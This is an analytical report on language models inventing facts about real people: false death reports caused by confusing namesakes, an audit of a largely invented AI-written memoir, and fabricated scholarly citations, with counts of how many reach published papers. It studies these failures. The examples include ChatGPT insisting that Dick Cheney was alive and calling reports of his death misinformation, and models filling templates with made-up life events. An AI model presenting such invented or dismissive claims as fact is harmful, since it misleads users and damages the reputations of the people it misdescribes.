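AI-written text may also attribute a real death to the wrong person. In *Death by AI*, the American humour columnist Dave Barry describes finding in July 2025 that Google's AI Overview, a machine-written summary above the search results, gave his date of death as 20 November 2024. According to PPC Land's *Google AI incorrectly declares journalist Dave Barry dead*, after he reported the error, the overview first dropped accurate information about his career but kept the death. It then replaced his achievements with those of another Dave Barry, a political activist from Dorchester who had died.

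That second version makes it likely that the reported death was also the activist's. TidBITS's *What Happened to Dave Barry?* found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and You.com all answered correctly. By then Google had corrected its overview too, so the comparison does not show whether the other systems would have avoided the original mistake. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls such mixtures "entity conflation" and reports that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech.

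Researchers can produce these mixtures deliberately. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) uses 500 names picked at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the entries that share a name. Each name belonged to 4.6 entries on average. Language models asked about such names can write biographies in which nearly every statement is true of somebody, but no single person fits them all. *Molecular Facts* (2024) examines biographies from this collection and often finds an "entity switch point," where a text about one person starts to include facts about another. The answer Hanff received is consistent with such a switch, since it gives three mostly accurate paragraphs about him and then reports his death.

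Giving models documents does not always prevent the confusion. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models sets of documents about different people with the same name and asked questions such as where Michael Jordan had studied. The models often merged the answers. Models do very well, though, when the information is already sorted by person. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models had to decide which of two scientists fitted an ambiguous description. Given only the names, they erred in 2.5 to 37 percent of cases, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Given a profile of each scientist, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning level made no errors, and the worst erred in 3.4 percent of cases. Search results are not sorted into profiles, which may be why Google's overview could still be wrong about Barry.

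A shared or similar name can mislead a model. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen3-8B, could tell if pairs of historical records from the Mongol world concerned one person or two. In all 13 of its errors, the model merged two different people. It had judged ten of those pairs correctly when the names were hidden. The comparison is small, and the overall effect of showing the names was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

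The namesake explanation also predicts more errors about moderately known people. Most pages that mention a very famous person's name are about that person, but a columnist or professor may share a name with several people who are about as well documented. A peak in errors about moderately known people would therefore not, by itself, favour the genre-template explanation over the namesake explanation.

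The false details are more informative because they can suggest how the error arose. A death borrowed from one namesake should keep the same date across requests and be traceable to a real person, and Barry's case fits this pattern. A death that merely fills in the template can change each time. Polanco's case fits this second pattern, because one namesake cannot have died on two dates five months apart.

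Engracia got even less consistent answers. Two days after DeepSeek had described him as a murdered labour leader, he asked the same question and it described him as a labour lawyer who had been a political prisoner from 1973 to 1986 and died in 2018. Later that day it described him as the living founder of Victory Liner, a Philippine bus company that began in the 1940s, which would make him about a hundred years old. No single namesake could fit all three descriptions. Victory Liner is real, but someone else founded it, so at least part of the third answer came from another person's biography. When Engracia, who has been a journalist for 53 years, asked about "Jun Engracia, the journalist," DeepSeek found no widely known journalist of that name. The model had apparently learned very little about him, and it attached his name to unrelated accounts of Filipino public figures.

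Hanff's case is harder to decide. Several people got similar answers, which suggests that something connected with his name linked him to a death. But a model often gives similar answers to the same question even when it is guessing. Hanff spent days searching the web for any hint that he had died and found none, so a false report about him is unlikely. His search is weaker evidence against a mix-up with another Hanff who had died, or with a colleague whose obituary mentioned him, because he was looking for news of himself.

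A model can turn someone mentioned in passing into a relative. The Irish Times columnist Fintan O'Toole (2025) found that an AI system had named Eileen Flynn as his wife. He traced the error to his own column about his secret wedding in 1983, which mentioned Flynn as a teacher whom a convent school had dismissed a few months earlier. The system also gave him members of the actor Peter O'Toole's family, while warning that the actor was not directly related to him. The template explains why the system gave him a family, and the mix-up explains the names, which came from people who appear near his name on the web.

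### False deaths in search results

False death reports can also appear without a language model. On 12 August 2026, Google's information card for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, showed that he had died that day. *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (McNeal, 2026) says the date apparently came from a vandalised Wikipedia page. In September, Google briefly listed the singer Billy Joel as dead, which his publicist, who had just been emailing with him, denied. *Billy Joel Very Much Alive After Google Mistakenly Declares Him Dead* (Galiher, 2026) attributes the error only to a "glitch." Altman's case looks like copying rather than invention, and Joel's could be either. Both men are far too famous for their cases to reveal much about the risk to moderately known people, but the cases do show that fame doesn't protect people when a system relies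 on a bad source.

ChatGPT has also made the reverse error of describing a dead person as alive. The newsletter abernathyroad reproduces a conversation from 5 November 2025, the day after the New York Times reported the death of former US vice president Dick Cheney. ChatGPT insisted that he was alive and suggested that reports of his death were satire or misinformation. Its training text would have contained many pages about Cheney as a living man, which is enough to explain the answer. There were probably too few pages about Polanco and Hanff to establish as firmly that they were alive.

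False obituaries on the web make it harder to tell whether a model copied a false death or invented it. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer, notes that for at least 15 years websites have republished obituaries to attract search traffic, and that they now use AI to rewrite them faster, often inaccurately. Gigacz describes junk articles of this kind that reported the death of Brian Vastag, who was alive. A search engine can retrieve such a page, and a later model may train on it. Someone in Hanff's position today might well find an article reporting the supposed death, and would then have to work out whether it was about a namesake or made up by another model.

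## Memoir: 366 generated memories checked against one life

A memoir consists largely of remembered scenes, each with a place, a few people and something the writer learned. A biography or an obituary can leave these details out. A stranger can look up a doctorate or a date of death, but usually only the subject knows whether she once cried at two in the morning over work she owed three people.

That scene comes from a gift book that Heather Renze, a technology executive, drafted with ChatGPT in July and August 2025. Its 366 entries, one for each day of a leap year, average 543 words. In each, a first-person narrator tells a story from Renze's life and draws a lesson from it. In *How an AI-written book shows why the tech 'terrifies' creatives*, Kleinman describes a similar gift, a book under her own name that an AI wrote from a few prompts from a friend. Renze had all 366 stories checked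 against records of her life, and *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* reports the results.

Renze, who also uses the name Heather Wilde, fits the term "moderately known" fairly well. *Heather Wilde*, a short profile on an old .NET Foundation website, credits her with overseeing the note-taking company Evernote's growth from thousands of customers to 100 million. She has also written two memoirs. A model could have learned the outline of her career from public sources, but probably not 366 separate incidents.

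### What the models had to work with

OpenAI's o3-pro designed the template for the entries, and GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high filled it in. According to the logs Renze recovered, these models received the template, two sample days containing some personal facts, and a quotation for each day. They did not receive her memoirs, talks or notes.

The logs may be incomplete. One ChatGPT conversation is titled "Bio-based Anecdote Generation," which suggests that someone supplied a biography. One entry also correctly describes a college interview at Kodak in which the interviewer asked how many gas stations the United States had. A model is unlikely to have guessed that, so it probably either learned the story from something Renze published or received it during the conversation.

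### Four verdicts

In July 2026, AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude compared the main scene of each entry with Renze's memoirs, 353,000 words of her published writing and talks, and several smaller sources. They did not use her ChatGPT conversations, because a generated story is not evidence for itself. They gave each day one of four verdicts. The examples below use Agnes Morbeck, the invented hydrologist with two children.

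| Verdict | What it means | Example for Morbeck | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records support the specific scene | She nearly abandons her doctorate, as her letters from that year confirm | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | The setting or people are real, but the records do not support the scene | She quarrels with a colleague at her real laboratory | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records relates to the scene | A stranger on a train gives her advice | 108 | 29.5% |
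| Contradicted | The records show that something in it is false | She watches her third child graduate | 19 | 5.2% |

Renze's main result is that 354 of the 366 days, or 96.7 percent, failed verification. This number combines the last three verdicts, but only the 19 contradicted days are proven false. The records neither support nor rule out the other 335. On these verdicts alone, the share of false scenes could be from 5.2 to 96.7 percent.

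It is probably close to the top of that range, because a model that has never seen an account of a memory can describe it correctly only by luck. But this conclusion comes from knowing how the entries were generated, not from comparing them with the records. If a human ghostwriter had interviewed Renze at length and then written the book, many true stories would also have failed that comparison, because nobody had written them down before.

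Renze could have settled many of the 335 cases by reading the scenes and marking which ones happened, but she ruled on only four points. In at least one of those rulings, she confirmed that details of her education were true after the agents had flagged them as false.

### Children, a car crash and an ocean crossing

Several false claims recur in the agents' notes. Renze grouped these into nine themes and used a script to search the notes for words related to each. The search found up to five days that mention children she does not have and five that inflate her role at Evernote. It also found mentions of a crash in adulthood, ocean sailing, a keynote speech in Antarctica and a course of chemotherapy.

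The theme counts include some true stories because the script counted any note that mentioned a theme. The five days for the adult car crash include 30 May, a verified story about a crash she survived as a teenager, and the four days for ocean sailing include a verified entry about moving from a house to a sailboat. The count of 19 contradicted days, however, misses some false claims. It includes none of the five days that match the search for the inflated Evernote role, perhaps because the role was not part of the main scene. The 5.2 percent is the share of days whose main scene the records contradicted, so the share containing some provably false statement could be higher.

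Several of the inventions distort something true. Renze did survive a car crash, but as a teenager. She lived on a sailboat in Mexico, but the generated narrator prepares to sail to New Zealand. She lived in a motorhome at Disney World, but the narrator takes "the kids" there in one. The false biographies of Monperrus similarly placed real institutions at the wrong stage of his career.

The invented children resemble those in ChatGPT's short biographies, but they appear far less often. A biography commonly includes family, while an inspirational diary entry needs only one scene, on any subject. If the models had assumed that Renze was a mother, children should have appeared in more than five of the 366 entries.

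The contradicted entries cluster by month, which suggests another possible cause. All three that mention the children are in August, all three that mention the adult crash are in April, and all three about ocean voyages are in December. A genre default should be spread more evenly over the year. If the models wrote neighbouring days in the same conversation, an invention in one entry would have become part of the text from which they predicted the next, much as Hanff's supposed death shaped ChatGPT's later answers. However, the agents that checked the book recorded their verdicts month by month, so they may also have noticed a false claim in one month and missed it in another. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because nobody recorded when the models wrote each entry.

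Renze did not classify the inventions as positive or negative, but she printed a summary of each contradicted day. Six of the 19 involve illness or injury. Four make her look more accomplished or adventurous, with a first keynote in Antarctica and the three ocean voyages. Most of the others are neutral, but one arguably diminishes her by making her afraid to apply to AntarctiConf, a technical conference she co-founded. This mixture suits a book of daily inspiration, where the narrator needs hardships to learn from. A general tendency to flatter would explain the voyages more easily than the illnesses and injuries.

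The 12 verified scenes are mostly public career facts or stories that Renze has told for years. Four concern Evernote, where she was employee number eight. This pattern fits the idea that models are more reliable about frequently stated facts, which they are more likely to have learned. But the agents were also more likely to find often-told stories in the records than private ones, so the audit would have produced some of this pattern even if the models were equally reliable about both.

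### How far the raters agree

Language models assigned the verdicts, so errors in checking could distort the results as much as errors in writing. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* acknowledges this circularity. According to its disclosure, an earlier version wrongly stated that humans had assigned the verdicts, until an outside reviewer caught the mistake.

Renze had two more models, from a different family than Claude, each rate a random sample of 60 days. One had already seen some of the audit's results, and the other had seen none. They agreed with the original verdicts on whether a scene was verified in 95.0 and 98.3 percent of cases, respectively. This agreement is weak evidence that the original verdicts were reliable, because the agents had marked only three days as verified in the first sample and one in the second. A rater that rejected every scene would have achieved the same percentages.

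Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all cases belong to one class, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* illustrates, and Renze does not report it for the choice between verified and not verified. For the four verdicts, it is 0.387 for the first rater and 0.573 for the second, which researchers conventionally call fair and moderate. The second rater agreed with the original verdicts on 82 percent of days, but the labels' frequencies alone would have produced 57 percent.

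Most disagreements were over whether to call an entry weak or unverified. One entry had Renze working 80-hour weeks at Evernote. Her job there is well documented, but we found no source for the hours. The original agents called the scene unverified, and both later raters called it weak. Either label fits the rubric because it does not define what counts as a setting.

This matters for Renze's main interpretation, that the models usually placed invented scenes in real settings. She writes that it would fail if unverified days dominated the failures. In the original audit, weak days outnumbered unverified ones by 227 to 108. The first re-rater found 26 of each, and the second found 49 weak and 10 unverified. A later rater, which saw only short excerpts from the records, found 16 weak and 43 unverified. It may have missed some real settings that the excerpts did not mention, but the claim depends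 on the rater and what the rater can see.

The count of provably false scenes is no more reliable. The first re-rater marked six of its 60 days as contradicted, while the original agents had marked two of the same 60. Only one day was marked as contradicted in both ratings.

Adding another model rater would help less than adding an independent one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten model judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, because they often made the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model judges tend to accept a wrong answer when they would have given it themselves. That bias should make a judge too lenient toward invented scenes, so it does not explain the high failure rate. Having Renze rate a sample of the scenes without seeing the existing verdicts would help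 more than adding another model.

### Repeating 60 days with newer models

In August 2026, Renze had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each write new entries for 60 of the days, using the same template, sample days and quotations. GPT-5.4 also wrote a third set using excerpts from her records. Models then rated all 180 new entries and the 60 originals, with no indication of which system had written each one.

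| Model and inputs | Verified | Weak | Unverified | Contradicted | Failed verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, 2025 | 1 | 16 | 43 | 0 | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4, documented 2025 inputs | 0 | 1 | 59 | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, documented 2025 inputs | 0 | 14 | 46 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, with excerpts added | 10 | 26 | 24 | 0 | 83.3% |

Without excerpts, neither newer model produced any verified scenes. The test could have missed a small improvement over 2025, since a model that got 5 percent of scenes right would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting none right in 60. But there is little reason to expect much improvement, because writing better does not give a model facts it lacks about a person's life.

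With excerpts, GPT-5.4 produced ten verified scenes, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0013). When Renze added the excerpts, she also told the model to use only corroborated material, to admit when it did not know something, and not to invent employers, events, people or dates. The gain could have come from the excerpts, the instructions or both.

Fifty of the 60 entries still failed, but the test was hard to pass. A program chose the excerpts by taking up to six words from the day's quotation and finding the lines in Renze's records that contained the most of those words. For a quotation about patience, it might therefore pick passages that used the word but told no story. The rater also received excerpts chosen by matching words, but from the entry instead of the quotation, so it might not see the passage that confirmed a true scene.

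The scoring also penalised abstention. Renze told the raters to mark an entry as unverified if it asserted nothing checkable, so if GPT-5.4 followed its instructions and wrote a reflection without a story, the entry counted as a failure along with the invented ones. Some of the 24 unverified entries may have been such reflections. Renze left the entries out of the public data to protect her privacy but offers them on request, so other researchers could check.

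### The missing comparison

The original task made failure likely because it required a personal story every day but gave the models almost none to use. They could reuse the sample days, recall something Renze had published, decline, or invent a story. The 96.7 percent therefore reflects the assignment as much as the models, and it cannot be used to estimate how often AI-written memoirs are false when the subject supplies the memories.

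It also concerns one woman, who commissioned the checking and wrote many of the records. An audit could cover more lives. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) used a digital archive of Black writing to assemble timelines for 156 people who rarely appear in the training text of the OLMo 2 models. They hid one event at a time and asked models to reconstruct it from the others. The best model succeeded in up to 59.7 percent of cases by a loose standard, which counted a guess as correct if it was similar enough in meaning to the real event. Renze's raters might have called many such guesses weak.

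Every version of Renze's test used the template, which is the most important gap in the evidence for the claim about genre. Her results would look the same whether the demand for an anecdote caused the models to invent one or the models invented stories about her however anyone asked.

Two studies of other subjects suggest that the form of a request can matter a great deal. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 artificial people and set them six writing tasks. The share of claims that went beyond what the facts supported ranged from 27 percent for choosing a birthday gift to 58 percent for describing the person's home. When asked to list what they could infer, the models got only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the inferences wrong. That request also told them to separate stated facts from inferences, which may have made them more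 careful, so the gap cannot be attributed to the writing task alone. Like Renze's main figure, the writing-task percentages count all unsupported claims, even those that happened to match the artificial person's full profile.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) changed only the format of the answer. One test showed models a social media post with the number of likes and replies, but none of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. When answering in ordinary prose, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials. When it had to fill in a form with required fields, it invented one in all 40. When the form allowed "insufficient evidence" as an answer, it never invented one.

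The form made much less difference to several other models because they invented reactions even without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 98 percent of trials in prose and 90 percent with the required form. In a second test, about a customer's call that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 always invented a mood when it had to pick one from a list. When it had to fill in a quotation from the customer, it wrote that none was available. A memoir entry is free text, like the quotation, so a model could respond to the template by writing that it has no suitable story. Usman's results therefore do not show that Renze's template forced the inventions.

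A direct test would give one model the same facts about a person and compare three prompts for entries of the same length. The first would ask for a reflection on the day's quotation, with no template or sample days. The second would use Renze's template and require a memory. The third would use that template but let the model omit the memory if it had no true one. Each entry would need a fresh conversation, so that an invented child in one could not carry over to the next. The sample days would also have to vary, because their details could encourage particular inventions.

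If invented scenes were common in the version that requires a memory and rare in the other two, that would support the claim that the template causes them. Something else would have to be the cause if they were just as common without the requirement. Running each version with and without excerpts from the person's records would separate the effect of the template from the effect of the missing facts.

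Such a test would need many subjects of differing fame to judge their own scenes without knowing which request had produced them. It should report abstentions separately. Asking for an obituary and a professional biography of each person would show whether surviving spouses and prizes replace the crashes and illnesses.

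## Citations: real-looking papers credited to real scholars

A scholarly citation varies far less than a remembered scene because it has a fixed set of fields, usually author, year, title, journal, volume, issue and pages, and each accepts a narrow range of values. A model trained on millions of reference lists can fill every field with something believable whether or not the paper exists.

References are also much easier to check than memories, because anyone with a scholarly database can look up whether a paper with a given title exists. Real papers cited with wrong details are harder to classify. Some researchers count them as hallucinations and others as errors in genuine references.

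Models rarely give references unless asked. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models questions from four academic fields, with and without a request for references. His software found 69,557 references in the answers where he had requested them and none in the 3,030 answers where he hadn't. This supports only the weakest form of the claim that invented details depend on the genre of the text, since a text without references can't contain a false one.

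### An invented marketing paper

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently they bought something, how often they buy and how much they spend. The model supplied a 2010 paper that does not exist. Niimi found real counterparts for several of its parts:

| Slot | Invented value | Real counterpart |
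|---|---|---|
| Authors | P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan, R. Sciandra, J. Sikora | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, who wrote a 2007 article on emotions and product preferences with Vijay Mahajan |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis," a 2005 article by Fader, Hardie and Lee |
| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | The same journal, which is real |
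| Volume, issue, pages | 12(1), 1–10 | None |

The first four words of the title come from a real one, and the rest are stock business phrases. Chitturi and Raghunathan are real coauthors, but their initials are wrong and their real article doesn't cover this subject. The volume and page numbers are plausible, since the journal published volume 9 in 2008, which would put volume 12 around 2010 or 2011, and the first issue of a volume normally starts on page 1.

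Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 merged several real references. The resemblances make this likely, but he inferred it from the output and did not trace the other two authors. If he is right, the false reference moved credit from the three people who wrote about RFM and CLV to two who wrote about something else.

### One dissertation, three titles

A user can also name a real scholar and ask a model for the details of their work. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without letting them search the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning," from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games," from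 MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong, as Kalai finished in 2001.

Each title would suit a computer scientist who studies learning theory, as Kalai does. The models had apparently learned his field but not his dissertation, much as Monperrus's models had learned that he led a software research group but not its name. Kalai and colleagues' theory of such errors is covered with the other explanations of why models guess.

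The three answers complicate the claim that false values cluster around whatever is typical of the genre. The titles use typical words, but these can be combined in so many ways that the models produced three different titles. Naser found the same pattern on a larger scale with ten models, which often cited the same real papers but rarely invented the same one. Titles cited by only one model matched a real paper 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 95.6 percent for titles cited by at least three.

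Names can cluster much more tightly. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models to make up experts for professional biographies and suggested no names. One version of Claude called the expert Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of 30 responses, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93 percent. These results show how narrow a genre default can be when the model isn't describing a real person, though the names were not errors, because the request was for fiction.

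Some of the same names also appear as authors in scholarly records. On Zenodo, a public repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records of papers that claimed to come from two journals that do not exist. Elena Vasquez was the name listed most often, on 77 papers. Someone registered nearly all the records in March and April 2026 but gave them publication dates from 2020 to 2023, which points to deliberate fraud rather than a researcher's careless use of a chatbot.

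### Papers that everyone cites

If models invent references because they have learned too little about the real ones, they should do better with highly cited papers. Each citation repeats a paper's authors, title and journal, so Niimi used citation counts to estimate how often each reference appears in the training text.

He asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science, then looked up all 100 on Google Scholar. He gave each reference two points if it was entirely correct, one if the paper existed but some details were wrong, and none if it was invented. His averages imply that 17 were entirely correct, 64 were partly wrong and 19 were invented.

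For the 81 real papers, Niimi measured how closely GPT-4.1's version of each reference resembled the true one, using a program that converts text into numbers representing its meaning. More heavily cited papers tended to have closer matches, with a correlation of 0.75 between similarity and the logarithm of the citation count. Above roughly 1,000 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced references almost word for word.

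In one partly wrong reference, GPT-4.1 gave the correct title, year and first author for a paper on a method called Mega. But it listed four co-authors instead of seven, and only one surname, He, matched. Niimi observed the same tendency in other partly wrong references, where the model got the first author and title right and filled in the rest with plausible details.

Niimi had to leave invented papers out of the correlation, so it isn't direct evidence about them. He also compared papers above and below the median of 818 citations, this time using all 100 references. The more cited half averaged 1.245 points and the less cited half 0.725. But invented papers have no citations. If he therefore put all 19 in the lower half, the real papers there averaged about 1.16 points, and most of the difference between the halves came from how he sorted the invented papers.

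The prompt may also have encouraged guessing. It required five papers per topic in a fixed format with no explanation, which Niimi says effectively prevented the model from answering "I don't know". That slightly overstates the restriction, because the prompt also included an instruction to leave a field blank if unsure. The model could omit a page number, but it had no obvious way to offer three papers instead of five. The threshold of 1,000 citations is a rough observation from one model, one discipline and 100 references, and it may not hold elsewhere.

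### Depression and less familiar disorders

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) at Deakin University in Australia instead varied how well known the topic was. They had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one general and one on digital treatments, and then searched for all 176 references.

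| Disorder | Public awareness and research | Invented, general review | Invented, digital treatments | Invented, both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | high | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | moderate | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | low | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

GPT-4o invented far fewer references about depression than about binge eating or body dysmorphic disorder. It did about equally badly on the latter two, so the share of invented references did not rise steadily as the topics became less familiar. Narrowing the topic also had no consistent effect, since the share was higher in the specialised review for binge eating but lower for body dysmorphic disorder.

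The difference between depression and the other disorders was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the test treated all references as independent. Those in the same review may not be, since an early invention can lead to others. Linardon and colleagues collected only one review for each prompt, and they acknowledge that repeating the prompts might have produced different rates.

Accounts of the study disagree about its totals, partly because the paper's own figures are inconsistent. Its table lists 35 invented references, 64 real ones with errors and 77 correct ones. The discussion instead gives 77 as the number of real references with errors, and the conclusion puts the share of all references that were invented or inaccurate at nearly two thirds. The table's counts put that share at 99 of 176, or 56 percent. Tech.co's *Study* (2025) reports that percentage correctly, but its headline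 says ChatGPT "fabricates" references more than half the time, although the figure for outright invention is 20 percent.

Newer models show no clear improvement over earlier ones. Walters and Wilder checked 636 references for *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), and Linardon and colleagues give their rates of invented references as 55 percent for GPT-3.5 and 18 percent for GPT-4. In neurocritical care, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates of 27 percent for a GPT model and 50 percent for Grok. The topics and prompts differed, so these figures do not form a trend.

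Naser gave older and newer models the same prompts and found that the newer ones did not always do better. The share of references his software could not confirm fell from 45.3 percent for GPT-4o mini to 11.4 percent for GPT-5 mini, but rose from 48.8 to 56.8 percent between two versions of Anthropic's small Haiku model. Most of the unconfirmed references were probably real papers with some details wrong, since 58 percent closely matched real titles. Only 6 percent resembled nothing in the databases.

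### Accuracy slot by slot

Models with web search still make citation errors, even though the correct details of most papers are online. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with search tools the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for references in BibTeX, a format that puts each detail in a labelled field. About 84 percent of the fields were correct, but only 51 percent of the references had every field right.

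| Slot | Popular papers | Little-cited papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author's surname | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Title | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 89.8% | 82.5% | 57.2% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |

A DOI is a permanent code that identifies one publication. Like a page range, it is arbitrary, so a model that hasn't learned it can't work it out from the rest of the reference. A wrong DOI can still look valid. In the Deakin study, 21 of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to invented papers led to real but unrelated articles.

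The high scores for authors are partly due to the test's design. The models received the first author's name in the request, and Rao and Callison-Burch counted the field as correct if that person's surname matched. When they required every author's surname, accuracy fell from about 91 to 80 percent. Some of the added errors were differences in how a name was written, but in a third of them the model had cut the author list short. Titles scored lower than authors even though the request supplied them, mainly because small differences in wording or formatting counted against them.

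Most of the wrong fields were empty. Of all the fields, 10.1 percent were missing, 3.5 percent were partly correct, 1.8 percent were invented and 1.0 percent came from another paper. The models therefore left some fields blank while filling in others, a pattern that is harder to see in a one-line biography or an invented anecdote. Page numbers were invented most often, at 4.5 percent.

The models searched for 97 percent of the papers, so the errors don't come from a failure to search. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that a model often finds the right paper and then writes the reference from memory instead of copying it. They can't confirm this from their data, because the companies' search tools don't show where each field in a reference came from.

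These results fit Niimi's, but they do not show whether errors peak at middling fame, because Rao and Callison-Burch left out moderately cited papers. The popular papers were the most cited in their fields, with medians from 500 to 3,567 citations, and the little-cited ones came from the bottom quarter for their journal or conference, with medians of 7 or lower. The recent papers also had few citations, but most had appeared after the models' training text ended, so their low scores reflect newness as well as obscurity.

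### Counting invented references in published papers

An invented reference in a chatbot's answer does little harm if someone checks it before publication. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many invented references end up in papers. They examined 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three of these, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, hold mainly papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, while PubMed Central holds published biomedical articles.

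The researchers first searched two large databases for each title and found matches for 95.1 percent. A language model then removed references to news stories and other non-academic sources, and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. After another database search, 1.54 percent remained unmatched. The researchers looked these up on Google Scholar and kept the ones that still seemed to have no match.

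Some of the remaining references cite real works that are missing from every database, and others misquote real titles, as authors did long before chatbots existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a baseline, the rate of unmatched references before language models came into wide use. The rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. They attribute the excess over the baseline to invented references, without deciding which individual references are false.

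By August 2025, the excess was 0.21 percent of references in bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent in arXiv and 1.91 percent in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Assuming the trends continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four collections for 2025.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. This suggests that the errors come from many researchers who accept some of a model's suggestions without checking them, rather than from a few who fill their papers with inventions. The rate of invented references tends to be higher in arXiv subfields where the estimated use of language models in writing is higher (r = 0.44). Editing and peer review catch few of the errors. When Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv papers to their published versions, 85.3 percent of the invented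 references were still there.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the unmatched rate would have stayed flat without language models. If databases became slower to list new work, or authors cited more material that databases don't cover, real references would be counted as inventions. The estimate also misses references that pair a real title with false authors, because these count as matches. Zhao and colleagues consider their total conservative.

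Another audit of PubMed Central found a far lower rate. The Chinese business reporter 林 (2026) interviewed its leader, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz became interested in the problem after a chatbot had added an invented reference to his own commentary. His team checked 125 million references and found that invented ones had risen from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. At about 51 references per paper, Zhao and colleagues' rate for August 2025 implies roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, about 25 times Topaz's figure for early 2026.

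Different methods probably explain much of the gap. Topaz's team had to identify each fabricated reference and may have missed many, whereas Zhao and colleagues count every unexplained increase in unmatched titles. Both audits show a steep rise, but the figure of 146,932 is much less precise than it looks.

Smaller audits with human checkers also found a rise. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in 20 papers from three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and in 275 from the same conferences in 2025. They caution that these references may not have come from chatbots, because false entries also appear in Google Scholar and reference-management software.

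### Who gets the credit

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) searched for false references in research on computing education. In one published reference list, they found a citation to a 2020 paper called "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study," credited to Andrew Luxton-Reilly, who co-wrote *Testing Our Foundations*. No such paper exists, and no article in the named conference volume begins on the stated page. The same list included a real title, "Conversing with Copilot," with three false authors in place of the three who wrote it.

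Zhao and colleagues examined whom such references credit, using the arXiv papers. Since they could not tell which unmatched references were inventions, they estimated the difference with a regression. In simplified notation, it is

$$Y = F + M + \beta p + \theta q + \text{remaining variation}.$$

Here $Y$ is a property of a reference, such as how many papers its authors have published, and $F$ and $M$ account for differences between fields and months. For an unmatched reference, $p$ is the probability that a model invented it and $q$ is the probability that it is an ordinary error, so the two add up to 1. Both are zero for a matched reference. For example, if the unmatched rate was 1 percent before chatbots and 1.5 percent in some later month, $p$ for that month would be about one third. $\beta$ estimates how much $Y$ differs between invented and real references.

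Authors named in invented references were 22.2 percent less likely than those in real references to match the profile of any real author, so models often invent the people along with the paper. The names that did match belonged to unusually prominent scholars, who had 68.8 percent more publications and 58.3 percent more citations than scholars named in real references from the same field and month. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names.

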